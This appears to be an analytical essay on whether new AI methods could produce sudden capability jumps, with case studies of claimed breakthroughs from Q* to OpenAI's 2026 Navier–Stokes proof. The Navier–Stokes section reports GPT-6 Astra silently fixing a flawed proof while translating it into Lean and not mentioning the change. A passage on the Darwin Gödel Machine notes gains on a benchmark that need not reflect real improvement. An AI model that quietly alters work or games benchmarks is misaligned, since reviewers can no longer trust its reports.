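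Human referees can check proofs, but they are slow. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project that gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions were unpublished. Thirty expert referees read 39 proofs written in ordinary language, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The referees also considered originality and clarity, which Lean does not check. They would have to repeat this work for every new system, whereas a program can mark millions of attempts during training.

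The 2025 olympiad gold medals are the best evidence that progress can spread beyond work that a program can check. Both models wrote complete proofs in English, and human graders accepted those for five of the six problems. But experts can usually agree within an afternoon on whether an olympiad proof is correct, while experienced managers may disagree about a business plan even after it has failed.

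Mathematics therefore probably shows roughly the fastest progress that search can produce with current models. If a new search method brought no jump in mathematics, a jump in law or business strategy would be surprising. A jump in mathematics wouldn't show that those fields were about to follow, but it would spread quickly to work that people can state as mathematics. A chip designer, for instance, still has to decide what a circuit should do, but can then write that down and have an AI system prove that the design does it.

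## Whether another jump is likely from here

Tree search let Go programs benefit from computing power that had helped them little before, and long reasoning later did the same for language models. Another jump would require spare compute and a method that can use it. Someone would also have to find that method before weaker versions of it had produced most of the gain.

### How much spare compute is left

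According to Brown's lecture slides, o1 worked on a problem for seconds, o3 for minutes, and OpenAI's olympiad model for hours. Systems built around today's models run for days or weeks. Going from ten seconds to a week is a roughly 60,000-fold increase. Another increase of that size would mean waiting about 1,160 years for an answer, so further gains have to come from faster chips, more efficient reasoning, or many models working at once.

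Long runs also slow research. Brown told Latent Space that if a model thinks for three weeks, its developers need at least three weeks to test it, so they could run at most 17 such tests in a row each year. He called this the strongest case for expecting powerful AI to take a long time to develop.

Extra compute still helps, though. The UK's AI Security Institute gave AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) different token budgets. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On hacking tasks, leading models with 2.5 million tokens had an 80% success rate on work that would take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on work that would take about 14 hours. Newer models gained more from a larger budget than older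 ones did.

Longer tasks need far more tokens. The table combines AISI's rough figures with an assumed price of $5 per million tokens and the $150 hourly wage that METR (2026) uses for skilled programmers.

| Time a skilled person needs | Tokens an agent needs | Cost of the tokens | Cost of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minute | Thousands | Under 5 cents | $2.50 |
| An hour | Millions | $5 or more | $150 |
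| A 40-hour week | Billions | $5,000 or more | $6,000 |

At these prices an agent is at least 50 times cheaper than a person for a one-minute task, but hardly cheaper for a week's work. Most of the cheap gains on long tasks have therefore been used up. Prices are falling, and Brown suggests a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. That would matter a great deal to ordinary users, but anyone willing to spend $1 million could have had it a year earlier.

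Companies are also using up their spare chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI as reporting that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. A share can grow 100-fold twice only if it starts at 0.01% or less, so OpenAI can't repeat that increase many times.

These conditions differ from those in Go before 2006 because existing methods already turn extra compute into better results in programming and mathematics, so a new method would have to beat one that works. The closest match to Go is work where extra compute doesn't help. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual compute budget. If someone found a reliable way to judge such answers, models could immediately use a thousand times more compute on each one and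 perhaps improve a lot. But a better search procedure wouldn't provide the missing verifier.

### Many agents and evolving programs

The simplest way to use more compute without waiting longer is to run many copies of a model. One copy divides up the task, others work on the parts, and they share notes and check each other's results. The recent result related to the Riemann hypothesis came from copies of Claude working together. Brown thinks billions of agents could build up knowledge together as people have. He compares today's models to cavemen, who had modern brains but no civilisation.

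He acknowledges in his slides that parallel methods use compute less efficiently than one long line of reasoning. Some work also has to happen in order. If a tenth of a project can't be divided, even a million agents can finish it at most ten times as fast as one agent. On OEIS Open, the benchmark of open conjectures, delegating to copies didn't help.

Agents could also compete, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing against itself. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, self-play leads toward a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Brown doubts that it would work nearly as well outside such games. Mathematics has no opponent, and he expects self-play to produce very strange behaviour there.

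Evolutionary search improves a population of programs. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a language model rewrites parts of the best programs, an automatic test scores the new versions, and the best of them start the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. Google DeepMind also said that AlphaEvolve had cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that saving equals about 32 hours of progress.

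Some later systems change themselves. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that would rewrite its own code, but only after proving that the change was an improvement. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists a recent descendant, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests each change on a benchmark instead of requiring a proof. This is much easier, but a program can score better on a benchmark without becoming better at anything else.

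Published successes also don't show how often these methods fail or what people could have done with the same money. METR compared AI models with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimates that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, to make training 1% faster. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did, but they were better value than people only up to about $3,000, which is enough for people to make training about 1.2% faster.

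METR's agents ran many unnecessary experiments, so a better setup would cost less, but METR doubts that it would greatly increase the largest speed-up the agents could find. One possible explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, and extra spending does little once they have found those.

### Thinking without words and planning with a learned model

A reasoning model writes out its thoughts one token at a time. Each token, chosen from 100,000 possibilities, carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the network's internal state consists of thousands of numbers. Some researchers therefore feed the internal state straight back into the network, so it can keep working on a problem without putting each step into words.

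The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has only 27 million adjustable values. In 2025, its developers reported that it scored about 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, after training on roughly a thousand examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, measured 32% on hidden puzzles and found that an ordinary Transformer of similar size did nearly as well when it used the same routine of repeatedly revising its answer. The unusual design therefore contributed little to the score, and success on puzzles doesn't establish that the approach would help a large general model.

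Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, wants AI to plan with a learned model of the world. Such a system learns, largely from video, to predict a compressed description of what will happen next. It then predicts the results of several sequences of actions, takes the first step of the sequence whose result best matches its goal, and plans again. MuZero does something similar in games, but LeCun wants a model that covers the physical world.

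In 2025 Meta, where LeCun then worked, tested this idea with a system called V-JEPA 2. The system learned from over a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings. It then used robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories to pick up and move objects, succeeding in 65% to 80% of attempts. The tasks were short and people specified the goals with pictures, so the results are little evidence about whether such a system could plan a business or a research project. Brown also thinks language models already develop a model of the world as they grow. If so, building one separately may add little.

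### Learning after release

Language models mostly stop learning when their training ends. They can take notes, but the network stays the same, so a model that has done a job for a year may have learned less from it than a new employee would. A model that kept learning could improve at thousands of jobs at once and combine what it had learned.

In 2025 researchers at MIT tried a version of this with SEAL, a system that writes its own study notes about a text and then trains on them. It later answered 47% of questions about the texts without access to them, compared with 33.5% for a model trained on the texts alone. But it gradually forgot earlier texts as it learned new ones.

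Choosing what to learn from is also difficult. A model that trains on an unselected sample of its own output learns nothing on average, because it already predicts that output as well as possible. New information has to come from selecting the good output or from the outside world. Byrnes expects language models to select badly, so that they learn their own mistakes, become more confident in them, and get worse over time.

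Agents that do real work could avoid some of this, because they get feedback from failed experiments and customer complaints. Developers could also collect the most useful results from a million copies of a model and train the next model on them. That would spread the benefit over many releases, so it would look more like faster progress than a sudden jump.

Many-agent systems and evolutionary search are already in use, so a large jump from either is less likely. Reasoning in internal states and learning after release are less developed, which leaves more room for a large jump, but there is less evidence that they will work.

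### Who is looking

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that leading AI companies have recently doubled or tripled their staff each year, so an obvious idea like the one behind EfficientZero should be less likely to go unused for years. But researchers can underestimate a good method even when they know about it. Brown says that one researcher left OpenAI for a competitor after the discovery behind o1 but before o1's release, and didn't think the discovery was very important. The competitor changed its whole research programme once o1 came out. Brown had also wrongly expected reasoning models to take a long time to develop.

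Byrnes thinks companies are especially likely to overlook parts of a different kind of AI. In his analogy, language models are aeroplanes and the AI he expects is a rocket. A better heat shield is useless to an aeroplane designer, and a company that judges every idea by whether it improves language models may likewise ignore an important one. Hiring more staff doesn't help if they all apply the same test.

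AI systems that do research could explore more approaches. Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives this as a reason to expect the next big advance sooner than Lindy's law suggests. The law gave a 25% chance of an advance as important as the Transformer within three years. If AI doubled the speed of research throughout that time, those three years would produce six years' worth of research at the original speed, and the chance would rise to 40%. This estimate assumes that AI is as useful for finding new approaches as for improving existing ones, which METR's experiment gives some reason to doubt.

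The companies' figures suggest that AI already helps a lot. Anthropic's researchers estimated that its Claude Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive, and the company says its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These figures are self-reported, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. Technical workers surveyed by METR put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that AI can't yet design and build its successor without people.

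### Can AI research sustain its own acceleration?

Better AI can speed up research, which produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong this loop has to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three numbers, and the product has to exceed 1:

return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of research on AI

The first number is about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, meaning that a 1% gain in efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 0.065 points. The second therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to make research at least about 15% more productive.

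Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI gave programmers little or no clear benefit. If researchers have become four times as productive since then, each point corresponds to a productivity gain of about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the gain per point is probably smaller.

A loop of this strength still amplifies progress. Suppose a company permanently increases its research effort by 10%. Its algorithms eventually become about 10% more efficient, and the better AI adds another 5.6% to its research effort. The next round adds about 3.2%, and so on, until the total gain levels off at about 23%.

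But the conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on some very uncertain numbers. If better software makes AI ten times as efficient each year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7% per point, so a gain of 9% would be enough. The average over 16 points may also hide a recent increase. If productivity doubled over the last four points, the current gain would be about 19% per point, above even the original threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call their estimates very loose and say they can't rule out a rapid, extended acceleration.

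The loop could also work for a while and then stop. Suppose two processes each use half of a company's training compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total compute needed falls by 45%, but further improvements to that process can never bring the total reduction above 50%. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will help more with some parts of research than with others. A spurt could look like a jump from a new method even if it came from hundreds of small improvements.

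Researchers disagree about how much such limits matter. In a simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that progress will be closer to linear, because adding agents brings more repetition and waste. Early data may not settle this. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that a loop can become self-sustaining before progress visibly accelerates, and that progress can be fast without a self-sustaining loop.

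### What forecasters assume

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's leader, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Later that year, the group's forecast dates moved slightly earlier again. The group's original model calculates the date from METR's time horizons and the growth of effective compute, so it includes new methods as part of a continuing trend and gives no separate probability that one of them will break it.

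*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a panel of experts' forecasts of when AI will outperform even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 2050, assuming that this happens before 2100. That date could fit either steady progress or a long wait followed by a jump, so it doesn't show which the panel expects.

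A METR survey from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, comes closer to giving a probability. Respondents estimated the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, so that three years of progress would fit into one. The median expert said 20%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) said 8%. A new method could cause such a change, but so could AI-run research or much higher spending, so the chance that a new method alone would cause it should be lower. The survey is also more than a year old, and respondents might give higher numbers now because of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

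In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts a sudden jump in capabilities once somebody finds the simple core of intelligence that he thinks language models lack. He doesn't claim to know when this will happen, so he gives no probability for the next few years.

The dates of past advances give a rough estimate of the chance of a smaller jump. OpenAI released o1 a little over two years ago, so Lindy's law gives about a one-in-three chance of another equally important method within the next year, and about an even chance within two. If that method produced the same gain in ECI points as o1, it would put AI about four months ahead of the trend that has held since 2024. A jump of several years is much less likely, because none of the candidate methods has yet produced a broad gain close to that size.

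## What was said of claimed breakthroughs at the time

People have to judge a claimed breakthrough before they can see the trend that follows it. To see how well they do this, we can compare what came out later with the original claim, what outsiders could check on the day it was made, and what experts said at the time.

### Go programs in 2007

A February 2007 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *I wasn't sure it would ever happen*, said that a computer could now play a decent game of Go on a small 9-by-9 board. It mentioned the paper behind UCT, the formula used in early Monte Carlo tree search, and linked to an article that described the new programs as not far from professional level.

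Outsiders could check much of what was claimed about MoGo, because the paper was public and the program was playing strangers on the Go server KGS. One reader reported that MoGo played at about 3 kyu there on the full board and routinely beat GNU Go, a well-known older program.

Most readers who commented weren't impressed. One considered Monte Carlo methods "more or less just" a faster, probabilistic way of pruning the tree of moves. Another pointed out that people usually play on the 19-by-19 board and concluded that computers still couldn't play Go. The reader who had mentioned MoGo doubted that it would keep improving with more computing power, but had become less confident that programs would need more than ten years to reach 1 dan.

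Zen reached 1 dan two years later. The remark about pruning describes the method fairly well, but its author underestimated how much Go programs needed a better way to prune. The linked article was too optimistic, since almost nine years passed before a program beat a professional without a handicap. The commenters were anonymous blog readers, so their comments don't show that experts dismissed the method.

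### Q*

On 22 November 2023, days after OpenAI fired and rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters and The Information reported that the company had made a breakthrough called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). According to Reuters, researchers had written to the board warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The discovery was a model that could solve grade-school mathematics. Hetzner (2023) explained the next day, in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, that Reuters had two anonymous sources for the letter.

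Outsiders could check almost none of the claims about Q*. Reuters hadn't been able to see the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board had never received one. Language Log's *Q* = Q + A* ?* (2023) quotes a *Wired* article noting that each outlet had only one unnamed source for what Q* could do. The reported ability was also not obviously new. Eight months earlier, GPT-4 had scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, though its training had included practice questions from the same collection.

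Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q* project* reviewed work companies had already published that might lie behind the rumour. OpenAI had made a model write 100 solutions to each word problem and used a verifier to choose the best. A small model with a small verifier did about as well as a model 30 times larger. In May 2023 OpenAI reported that checking every step worked better than checking only whole solutions, but it had needed people to label 800,000 steps. Researchers at Princeton and DeepMind had tried a tree search over lines of reasoning. OpenAI had also hired Noam Brown, who said he wanted to generalise the search methods used in poker and similar games.

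From these clues, Understanding AI guessed that Q* combined a language model with search like AlphaGo's, and perhaps with reinforcement learning. It doubted that this was the decisive breakthrough or a threat to humanity, but thought it could be an important step. LeCun, then at Meta, thought Q* was probably an attempt at planning. *Possible OpenAI’s Q* breakthrough and DeepMind’s AlphaGo-type systems plus LLMs*, a forum post that collected reactions, includes a much bolder prediction that OpenAI had probably solved planning for small models and only had to scale it up.

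Two statements link Q* to o1. In July 2024 Reuters reported, based on an anonymous source, that an OpenAI reasoning project called Strawberry had previously been known as Q*. When OpenAI released o1 two months later, Brown, one of its developers, publicly identified it as Strawberry. OpenAI has never explained what Q* was, but Altman called the reports about it an "unfortunate leak", which suggests that they had some basis.

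The research was probably important, since it seems to have led to a model that put AI eight or nine months ahead of its trend. The rumour appeared almost ten months before that model. The most popular technical guess was only partly right. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers mattered a great deal, but DeepSeek later built a similar model without tree search.

The alarm held up much less well. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's review, which attributed Altman's firing to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI commissioned the review, so it isn't fully independent, but nobody has produced the letter. Reasoning models may still turn out to be dangerous, but that wouldn't make the story about the letter true. However, anyone who rejected the whole rumour because of the letter would have missed an early sign of o1.

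### o3 and the price of a high score

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1. It scored 75.7% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute. GPT-4o had scored 5%.

The public couldn't use o3 yet, but the ARC Prize organisation had tested it on puzzles that weren't public, which is better evidence than a company's own chart. ARC Prize disclosed that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. It reported a cost of about $20 per puzzle for the cheaper setting, but OpenAI asked it not to publish the price of the other, which used about 172 times as much compute. If cost scaled with compute, that setting would have cost about $3,400 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person.

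François Chollet, who created the benchmark, called o3's result a "surprising and important step-function increase" in what AI could do. He didn't think o3 was AGI, and he expected it to score below 30% on the next version of the test even with a lot of compute.

François Chollet was right that o3 would struggle with the next version of the ARC-AGI benchmark. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, though it wasn't the model ARC Prize had tested in December 2024. On ARC-AGI-1, the released model scored 53% at its medium setting, far below the December score that had made o3 famous.

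In early 2025 ARC Prize thought the December result might have cost as much as $30,000 per puzzle, but by the end of the year it estimated about $4,500. By then, GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% for $11.64 per puzzle, almost 390 times less. It also scored 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2. The ability was therefore real, and dismissing it because of its price would have proved wrong within a year.

The size of the jump depends almost entirely on which earlier trend it is compared with. Plain language models went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, or about 1.25 points a year. At that rate, the 70.7 points from GPT-4o to the cheaper o3 result equal 57 years of progress. But programs built specially for the puzzles improved from 33% to 55.5% during 2024 alone, though on a different hidden set. At their rate, the cheaper o3 result was about 0.9 years ahead of them and the expensive one about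 1.4. The second comparison seems fairer for judging the benchmark record, because those programs were o3's real competition. The first shows how quickly general models were catching up with specialised ones.

### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the small AI company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the best open model in the world. It was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that he said had learned to notice and correct its own mistakes. According to Shumer's figures, it matched or beat leading commercial models on several tests and scored 99.2% on GSM8K.

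Shumer had released the model's weights (the numbers that make up its network), so outsiders could test it immediately. His GSM8K score was suspicious even without a test. Hugh Zhang, a researcher who had studied the benchmark, pointed out that more than 1% of its answer key was probably wrong, so a model that solved every problem correctly should score below 99%.

The first reactions were enthusiastic, but within days the testing company Artificial Analysis found that the released model did worse than the ordinary Llama 3.1. Shumer said the upload had gone wrong and gave testers access to a version on his own servers. That version did better, though not as well as he had claimed. Users then found signs that it was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude.

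Shumer apologised. In October his partner Sahil Chaudhary, who had supplied the training data, published an account of what had happened. He blamed a bug in the scoring code for the inflated mathematics results and lowered the GSM8K score to about 95%. No one has shown that the method produced the advance Shumer announced.

Exactly a week after Shumer's announcement, OpenAI released o1, a model that really had learned to correct its mistakes. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from Reflection that the idea was empty. The idea was plausible in both cases, and only tests by other people could show which model worked.

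### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 the start-up Sapient Intelligence credited the success of its tiny Hierarchical Reasoning Model on ARC-AGI-1 to a design inspired by the brain. One part of the network makes slow, abstract plans and another does fast, detailed calculations. The code was public, so outsiders could run the model and remove parts of it.

Many commentators took the result as evidence that a new design could replace huge language models. But ARC Prize's tests in August, including a comparison with an ordinary Transformer, showed that the design contributed little. The model scored only 2% on ARC-AGI-2, and much of its performance on the older puzzles came from repeatedly revising its answers and training on the example grids of the test puzzles.

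The repeated revision, which had received less attention than the brain-inspired hierarchy, turned out to be useful. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, dropped the hierarchy, kept the revision, and reported 45% with a network about a quarter of the size. ARC Prize later measured 40%. The original system's score had therefore been mostly real, but people had wrongly credited it to the hierarchy.

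### Ten Erdős problems that already had solutions

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. He added that all of them had been open for decades.

GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers, where anyone could check them, and had not produced the proofs itself. Thomas Bloom's website listed the problems as open, but he explained that "open" meant only that he personally didn't know of a solution. He called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called it embarrassing. Weil deleted the post within days.

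Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicised the results, said that finding such papers was valuable in itself. He had a point, because mathematicians often use different words for the same idea, so a search for the obvious terms can miss a solution. The ability was useful, but nobody would have called it a breakthrough if Weil had described it correctly.

In January 2026, within three months of the false claim, the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI tools had solved Erdős problem 728 more or less by themselves, with no earlier solution that he knew of. This contradicted people who had taken the October mistake as proof that language models could only repeat known mathematics. By the following autumn, AI systems had solved several of the harder Erdős problems.

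### One model with two scores

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for it on ARC-AGI-3. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory. OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the benchmark.

ARC Prize had run both tests, so there was no doubt about the scores. It treated the lower score as the fair comparison with other companies' models and said it wasn't claiming Astra was AGI. The Next Web attributed the higher score to the harness instead of the model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI.

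The dispute is mostly about what a score should measure. A customer who uses Astra with OpenAI's software gets a system that plays these games almost perfectly, as the 99.9% score correctly shows. Measuring how much better the model is than its predecessors requires keeping the software the same. With the standard harness, Astra led Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% in July, by 32.5 points. Comparing 99.9% with 30.2% would more than double the lead, to 69.7 points, but much of the difference would come from software that Opus 5 didn't have.

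Even the smaller lead is large for less than two months, but people who focused on the disputed 99.9% could easily overlook it, just as those who wrote the headlines about saturation gave too little weight to the harness.

### A checked proof that hardly anyone understands

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians have wanted to know whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which is called a blowup. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had found a blowup.

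The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, states it in four versions. Two ask for a proof that smooth flow lasts forever. The other two ask for an example of smooth flow breaking down, and they allow an outside force to act on the fluid. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) explains that OpenAI claimed to have solved the two breakdown versions. Whether smooth flow can break down without an outside force remained open.

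The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once for about 88 hours and produced roughly 130 billion tokens. That is about 4,000 times as many tokens as the copies of Claude used for their recent result related to the Riemann hypothesis. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the cost at $6 million to $10 million.

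On the day OpenAI announced that it had solved Navier-Stokes, how much outsiders could check depended on when they looked. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) described an announcement made on a call with reporters, but OpenAI's page that day linked to a written proof and a version in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the same day that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence, though its judgement of the proof's importance depended on the result surviving further scrutiny.

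Two weeks later, NPR found that few mathematicians thought the proof was wrong, because the Lean code had passed the check. But almost nobody had learned anything from the 166-page paper, which Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said wasn't written for humans. The result had surprised OpenAI's researchers. The company had set the system to work on all six unsolved Millennium problems, and OpenAI's Brown said they hadn't expected it to solve any.

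*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, October 2026) showed that the Lean proof and the written one are different. The paper gives a small example of how translation into Lean can hide an error. Suppose someone wants to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, since at x = 0 the first expression equals 1 and the second −1. When asked to translate the faulty proof into Lean, GPT-6 Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and produced a valid proof that Lean accepted, although the original argument was false.

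They found similar differences in OpenAI's work. One estimate in the paper requires control over four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and so proves something weaker. Another estimate has a different bound and a different argument in Lean. Bastounis and his co-authors say the Lean code supports the theorem but can't show that the paper's proof is correct. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

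The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" but that it would take its time over the review. In December, UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying the BBC, reported that people still hadn't verified the solution as confidently as a newer claim about the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had published the proof of the hypothesis, 17 million lines of Lean, in November after working with Claude. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof the next day, although nobody had read all of it.

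The Navier–Stokes result is probably correct, but the size of the advance in AI is much harder to judge, because mathematicians were already close. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told NPR that everyone had expected this to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on closely related problems for almost a year, with the help of Claude and older OpenAI models, and made a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI began its attempt on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems.

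Buckmaster also suspects that OpenAI's system benefited from drafts he had entered into the company's coding tool. OpenAI first said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but later said an internal investigation had established that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system. Even without a leak, knowing that a problem can probably be solved makes spending millions of dollars on it more attractive.

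On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a blowup with no outside force, which would settle the version OpenAI had left open. They hadn't yet released a file of numerical data needed for a key step, so nobody could fully check the claim.

### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an internal model, covering 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt.

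Outsiders could read everything, but doing so would take a very long time. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one of those had been formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

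OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 more, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Many of the manuscripts depend on each other, so one mistake can invalidate several results, and the number of manuscripts overstates the number of independent successes.

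Experts disagreed sharply. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that a person who had achieved the release's partial advance on the Riemann hypothesis would get "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. That advance came weeks before Alpöge's claimed proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Both could be right, since a badly written paper can contain an important result.

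By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The three withdrawals, 0.4% of the total, are a poor guide to the true error rate because few people have read the rest closely.

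OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried, which allows a rough estimate of the success rate. If each of the 372 groups answers one problem, the model is claimed to have made at least some progress on about 9% of the problems tried. If 42% of those groups have a Lean proof, the verified share is about 4%. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, which would show what kinds of problem it can't solve.

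The manuscripts are better evidence of a capable model than the Navier–Stokes proof is, because most of them needed only one agent and modest compute. They still don't establish a sudden jump, because nobody has published a comparison with older models on the same 4,000 problems.

On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more major results. It released the proofs of two but kept back a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics, is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, other mathematicians can't check it, just as reporters couldn't check Q*.

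### Mistakes in both directions

These cases can't give an error rate, because they were chosen for being well known and because their outcomes differed. The table leaves out claims that quietly came to nothing and good methods that nobody noticed, so it shows only what kinds of mistake are possible. The last column gives where each claim stood in December 2026.

| Case | Too much belief | Too little belief | What is known now |
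|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS in Go, 2007 | Thinking programs were close to professional level | Dismissing the method as faster pruning | Real, and the basis of years of progress |
| Q*, 2023 | Accepting an alarming letter that nobody had produced | Rejecting the research along with the letter | Probably led to o1; the alarm is unsupported |
| o3 on ARC-AGI-1, 2024 | Expecting the score to carry over to harder puzzles | Writing it off because of its price | Real; 0.9 to 57 years ahead, depending on the trend |
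| Reflection 70B, 2024 | Trusting the developer's own scores | Concluding that training models to correct themselves was an empty idea | Claimed advance never confirmed |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model, 2025 | Crediting the brain-inspired design | Overlooking the repeated revision of answers | Useful result, mostly from other parts |
| GPT-5 and Erdős problems, 2025 | Mistaking published solutions for new ones | Assuming that AI couldn't find new ones | False, but true of later systems |
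| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | Comparing 99.9% with scores from another harness | Ignoring the large gain with the standard harness | Both scores valid; meaning disputed |
| Navier–Stokes, 2026 | Treating the Lean check as a check of the written paper | Expecting the system to solve no Millennium problem | Probably correct; human review unfinished |
| 722 manuscripts, 2026 | Counting every manuscript as a solved problem | Dismissing them all because of errors or bad writing | About 42% of main results have Lean proofs |

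## Tests that separate a real jump from hype

A simple check would have caught most past mistakes about these claims. Outsiders can run some checks within days of an announcement, but others take anywhere from weeks to more than a year.

| Test | Earliest answer | Mistake it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Same harness for old and new models | Days | Crediting a model with gains from the software around it |
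| Scores compared at equal compute | Days | Mistaking heavier spending for a better method |
| Fresh or private problems | Days to weeks | Mistaking remembered answers for ability |
| Ablation | Weeks | Crediting the wrong part of a system |
| Wide range of tasks | Weeks | Mistaking a gain in one field for a general one |
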